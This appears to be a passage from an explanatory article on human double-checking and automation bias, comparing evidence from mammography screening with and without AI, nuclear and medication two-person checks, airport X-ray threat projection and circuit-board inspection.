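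The number of errors found in 20 minutes also depends on both speed and care. A manager who reads two documents thoroughly may find fewer errors than one who skims all five. In the Panda experiment, everyone inspected every board, so second checkers could not score lower by running out of time.

The recruitment experiment is more like the Panda study in how it measured effort. Dell'Acqua recorded which information recruiters uncovered and how long they spent on each résumé. Some recruiters worked without AI, like solo inspectors. But recruiters had to decide on every candidate, with a recommendation in front of them, whereas an inspector can pass over a scratch without deciding whether it is a defect.

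The fact-checkers also saw how confident the AI was about each statement, so they could tell where their own judgement was most useful. Panda's marks didn't show its confidence, so an unmarked area looked the same whether the robot was certain or nearly undecided. A robot that highlighted doubtful areas could direct the second checker's attention to them, but the checker might then be even less likely to look carefully at a crack the robot had confidently missed.

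## Evidence from clinics, airports and factories

Radiologists, nurses and airport screeners have training and responsibility that most participants in laboratory experiments lacked. But their employers seldom record how hard they search. Supervisors also rarely know how many errors there were, so they can't tell how many a second checker missed.

Breast screening provides the best evidence from real work, because many missed cancers are diagnosed later. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round of screening. Adding interval cancers to those found at screening gives an estimated total, and sensitivity is the share of that total found at screening. This measure understates how well radiologists read mammograms, since some interval cancers weren't visible on them.

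### What a second radiologist adds

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed up 99,013 examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing each other's decisions. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%. The second readers also recalled 530 healthy women for further tests.

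With the cancers that doctors diagnosed over the next two years, the known total was 866. The first readers had found 71% of them. If the two readers' misses had been unconnected, the second readers should have found about 71% of the remaining 250, but they found only 33%. In the equation that nuclear engineers use, this gives a degree of dependence of

*a* = (0.67 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.54

which is slightly above the handbook's "high" level, and more than twice the estimate from the Panda experiment. Copying can't explain it, because the second readers didn't see the first decisions. Much of it probably comes from cancers that nobody could have seen at the time.

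Still, every radiologist knew that a colleague would read the same images. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure radiologists would read the same way without a second reader. Their results show that a second reader finds more cancers, but not whether either reader was as careful as someone working alone.

### Hiding the first radiologist's decision

Between 2009 and 2011, Klompenhouwer and colleagues compared blinded and nonblinded reading of 87,487 mammograms in the south of the Netherlands. The screening programme switched between the two methods every month. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), sensitivity was 83.1% with blinded reading and 75.5% when the second reader knew the first reader's decision. Interval cancers were less common after blinded reading (1.5 per 1,000 women compared with 2.1), but more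 healthy women had to return for tests (2.6% compared with 2.2%).

Blinded pairs found 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women than nonblinded pairs, as one would expect if second readers relax after seeing that a colleague has cleared a mammogram. But the difference is suspiciously large, because the blinded second readers in Coolen's study added only 0.8 per 1,000 in total. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the nonblinded second readers added nothing. Chance probably exaggerated the difference, which was not significant on its own (*p* = .14).

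Cooper and colleagues studied a much larger group, 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres, and found no such loss. Sensitivity was 82.4% with blinded reading and 82.6% without. Seeing the first reader's decision did influence the second readers. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. But when the first reader had cleared her, the second reader recalled her about equally often, 2.32% of the time with the decision visible and 2.33% without.

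Recalling the same number of women doesn't necessarily mean finding the same number of cancers. One can check this from the published totals by subtracting the cancers that first readers detected from all those found at screening.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| Cancers only the second reader detected | 289 | 584 |
| Interval cancers within three years in women not recalled | 724 | 1,346 |
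| Second reader's share of these cancers | 29% | 30% |

Seeing that a colleague had cleared a woman therefore made no visible difference to how often the second reader caught a missed cancer. This is the most direct field evidence against loafing by second checkers, at least with human partners. It is also evidence against the prediction that second checkers will examine the marked items carefully and neglect the rest, because the English readers were more likely to agree with a colleague's recall but no worse at catching a colleague's misses.

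The comparison has weaknesses. Most centres used one method almost exclusively, so differences in staff or patients between centres could hide an effect. Second readers also did better than first readers under both methods, perhaps because more experienced radiologists tended to read second. Cooper and colleagues recorded decisions and outcomes but not how readers searched.

The rules for settling disagreements may partly explain why the English and Dutch results differ. In the Dutch study, any disagreement led to a recall, so a nonblinded second reader who disagreed with a colleague's clearance sent the woman to hospital on their own judgement. In England, a third reader or a group reviewed disagreements. Radiologists may be more willing to raise a slight doubt if somebody else will look again.

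### Screening with AI

The Swedish MASAI trial is the largest randomised test of a radiologist working with a machine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. Half had their mammograms read by two radiologists, as is standard. For the other half, an AI system marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

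According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI than with standard double reading and had 44% less screen-reading work. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard double reading (*p* = .031), and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial's results make it unlikely that AI increases interval cancers by more than 18%.

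The trial compared one whole method with another, which is the comparison a hospital needs when deciding whether to adopt the system. But it does not show whether radiologists searched unmarked areas less carefully because the AI had already examined them, since the AI's own detections could have more than made up for any loss. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to take the cancers that the AI missed and find out how many the same radiologists would have found without it.

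A Korean study comes closer to comparing a solo inspector with one helped by a machine, because only one radiologist read each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. Again, the gain is for the radiologist and the AI together.

### The examinations that the AI considered normal

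In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they were about to clear an examination it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software that displayed these results. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

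The AI assessed every examination, including those of women whose radiologists never saw the result. Researchers can therefore compare how radiologists read examinations the AI rated "normal" with and without seeing that tag. This is similar to studying how people inspect boards that a robot has passed.

| Examinations the AI considered normal | At least one radiologist used the AI software | Neither radiologist used it |
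|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists found a little over half as many cancers per examination when at least one of them could see the tag. At the rate of those working without it, they would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. This looks like the Panda result, but the numbers are small, the groups weren't randomly assigned, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The radiologists with AI recalled a slightly larger share of these women, so they weren't more reluctant to raise an alarm. Perhaps they recalled the wrong women, or perhaps fewer women in that group had cancer.

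The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, far more than the about 16 cancers that radiologists may have missed because of the tag. Anyone looking only at total detections would therefore see a large improvement and no sign of a weaker human check.

Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. The tagged images were probably easier to read, so the difference alone isn't evidence of loafing. Eisemann and colleagues could not time the radiologists who worked without the software, so nobody knows how long they would have taken on the same images.

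The time radiologists saved on tagged examinations may also have been well spent elsewhere. They averaged 39 seconds per reading on these and 67 seconds on all others. At those rates, they spent about 84 hours on tagged examinations for every cancer they found, compared with about 1.2 hours on the others. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. A quick look may therefore be a reasonable use of a radiologist's time, as it was for the second checker inspecting cheap circuit boards.

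### When the AI misses a cancer

Researchers have tested how radiologists respond to a machine's errors by giving them images for which the researchers already knew the right answer. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British screening programme examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, a larger drop than the gap in the Panda experiment.

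Readers became less willing to recall anybody when they had AI, which complicates the seemingly obvious explanation of automation bias. The AI had also marked 14 healthy cases as suspicious. Readers who simply followed it would have recalled more of these women than they did without AI, but they correctly cleared 39% of them with AI and only 21% without.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much a general reluctance to recall could have lowered sensitivity. For false alarms to fall from 79% to 61%, a reader's threshold must rise by about 0.53 standard deviations. The same rise would cut sensitivity from 71% to about 51%, which would account for 20 of the 32 points lost. The calculation treats group medians as if they belonged to one reader, but it suggests that much of the drop came from this reluctance, perhaps because readers remembered the cases or because low suspicion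 scores reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images had three AI marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on her images without AI, and only two did so with it.

The readers also searched slightly less. An eye-tracker recorded 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 without AI. This 6% fall seems too small to explain why readers detected almost half as many cancers, so most of the change must have been in what they noticed or decided. In the Panda experiment, too, the way people searched did not seem to explain why they missed more errors.

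Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar shift in Sweden. Three radiologists read 758 examinations in pairs, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Their average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed.

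These radiologists became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and they took less time. In signal detection terms, the distance between the two bell curves grew from about 1.3 to 1.75 standard deviations. But their threshold for calling an examination positive also rose. Between them, they changed 168 assessments from positive to negative and only six the other way. They had evidently seen something suspicious in those 168 examinations six weeks earlier, so a failure to look probably doesn't explain most of the missed cancers. The AI's verdict seems to have persuaded them that what they saw was not cancer.

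Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists AI suggestions about how suspicious each mammogram was, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

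In all of these tests, the AI made mistakes far more often than it would in a screening clinic, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Either difference could change how much they relied on the AI. Radiologists in a clinic might go for weeks without seeing a cancer that the AI had missed, which would give them more reason to trust it.

### Where radiologists look

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an eye-tracking study, found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, and looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. The share of the breast they looked at directly fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, while their total reading time stayed about the same, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The averages in the Panda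 experiment could have hidden this kind of change in attention.

Reading time alone would have shown no loss of effort. Whether the shift in attention counts as loafing depends on what the radiologists were trying to do. If the AI is usually right about where to look, concentrating there is efficient, and their better results suggest that it was. This search pattern would do harm only when the AI had marked nothing near the cancer.

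### An AI or a colleague as the first reader

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, made almost the same comparison that was missing from the Panda experiment. Four radiologists in Strasbourg checked the mammograms of 220 women after either an AI or one of five other radiologists had read them. For each case, the researchers randomly chose the first reader and whether to reveal who it was. They displayed everyone's marks as identical boxes.

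The radiologists who read second were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first reading from the AI as one from a colleague. If people relied more on machines than on colleagues, we would expect the opposite. But most of the corrections were of false alarms, which people can fix by looking at a marked spot. Counting AI and human first readings together, the radiologists corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%).

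The radiologists found 85.2% of cancers when they read after the AI and 90.7% when they read after a colleague, although the AI and the human first readers had been about equally sensitive. Distrust of the AI is at least as good an explanation for this difference as less careful searching. The second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, which is about 7% of the cancer cases they read after it and enough to account for the whole difference.

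Knowing who had read first seemed to make the radiologists more critical. Sossavi and colleagues report that the share of errors the radiologists corrected rose from 13.6% to 19.1% (*p* = .029). Those percentages can't be shares of errors corrected, because by the paper's own counts the radiologists corrected 213 of 446 errors, or 48%. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, since a separate analysis also found that the radiologists made more correct final decisions when they knew who had read first.

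Distrust of AI also appears in a working clinic. In a trial of about 55,000 women in Stockholm, an AI was a third reader alongside two radiologists. According to DOTmed, a news site for the medical equipment trade, radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged.

These results are consistent with the missed cancers in the British test. Radiologists may be sceptical when a machine marks something because they can look at the spot and judge for themselves, but when it marks nothing, they have no particular spot to judge.

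### Double checks of medicines and in nuclear plants

Hospital staff have described something like social loafing. Cymek summarises interview studies in which double-checking a medicine dose appeared to reduce individual responsibility and effort. According to the interviews, people also neglected the check when they were short of time and tended to defer to authority.

Only the loss of responsibility and effort counts as loafing. A nurse who skips a check because three patients are waiting may care just as much as before. A nurse who notices a wrong dose but doesn't challenge a senior doctor has checked properly and then failed to act. Loafing, time pressure and deference can all let the same error through, but they need different remedies, and interviews can't show how many errors each one causes.

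A safety review at a British nuclear company produced similar findings. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) found that checks had become habitual, and that staff paid less attention and did little to appraise each other's work. Staff believed that somebody else would spot any errors. Two-person checks had come to seem superficial, which had lowered people's opinion of other safety checks too.

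It is harder to tell how much harm this did. Watson and Sides write in their summary that a large proportion of human failures involved checking, but in the main text they write that a large proportion of checks failed routinely. These are very different claims, and the paper gives no figures for either. Watson and Sides recorded what staff believed and what had gone wrong, but did not compare people checking second with people checking alone.

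In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (2023), McMullan, Urwin and colleagues searched for quantitative studies outside healthcare and found only nine: two on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing, and four psychological studies of proofreading and visual search. None showed that two people detected errors better than one.

The review is weaker evidence against two-person checks than it sounds, because studies, particularly small ones, can fail to show an advantage that exists. The aviation and chemical studies probably include the simulator experiments by Skitka, Mosier, Domeinski and Cymek, so the review largely covers the same laboratory evidence. It also leaves out mammography, where second readers clearly find additional cancers. The review does show that industries have relied on two-person checks for decades with very little evidence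 about how well they work.

### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb, and they rarely learn that they have missed one. Airports address both problems with threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the weapon were real. A message then shows that it was artificial, so screeners learn at once whether they caught it.

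The fake threats make targets less rare, which should counter the low-prevalence effect. They also let a supervisor judge each screener's work, which should reduce loafing. So if detection improves, it is hard to know why. Laboratory results for bursts of frequent targets, the closest equivalent, were mixed.

An airport can calculate the share of inserted fake threat images that each screener finds, but a factory can't do the same for defects it doesn't know about. The airport's figure may be higher than the share of real weapons screeners would find, because they may learn to recognise the inserted images or real smugglers may hide things better.

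Airport screening also provides little evidence about second checkers. As Cymek describes it, one screener flags suspicious items and another examines those further. Bags that the first screener passes don't get this further examination, so a second screener has no chance to neglect them.

### Checking circuit boards after a machine

Electronics factories already use machines for the inspection job that Panda simulated. In automated optical inspection, a camera photographs each board and software flags anything unexpected. Often, a person then reviews only the flagged spots and leaves the rest of the board to later electrical tests.

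That arrangement makes the problem found in Berlin less likely, because nobody expects the person to search the unmarked areas. But workers may start dismissing the marked areas without looking. If 95 of every 100 flags are harmless, a worker who does this will be right 95% of the time. Panda made no false alarms, so the Berlin experiment can't show how people behave after hours of them.

Neither the mammography studies nor the nuclear review measured loafing by people who recheck circuit boards. A factory's ordinary records would not reveal it either, because they don't show how many defects the machine missed. Faults found in later tests or customers' returns would help estimate that number, although some cracks grow only after the board has left the factory.

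A factory could borrow the airports' method and plant boards with known defects. Inspectors would have to see some of these boards presented as passed by the machine and others as unchecked, to separate the effect of the machine's check from the difficulty of the defects. If detection fell from 85% to 66%, as it did when people inspected after Panda, about 80 planted defects in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop. The factory would need more if a few inspectors accounted for most of the misses. It would also have to keep planted defects rare, because inspectors who find one every few minutes may search harder than usual.
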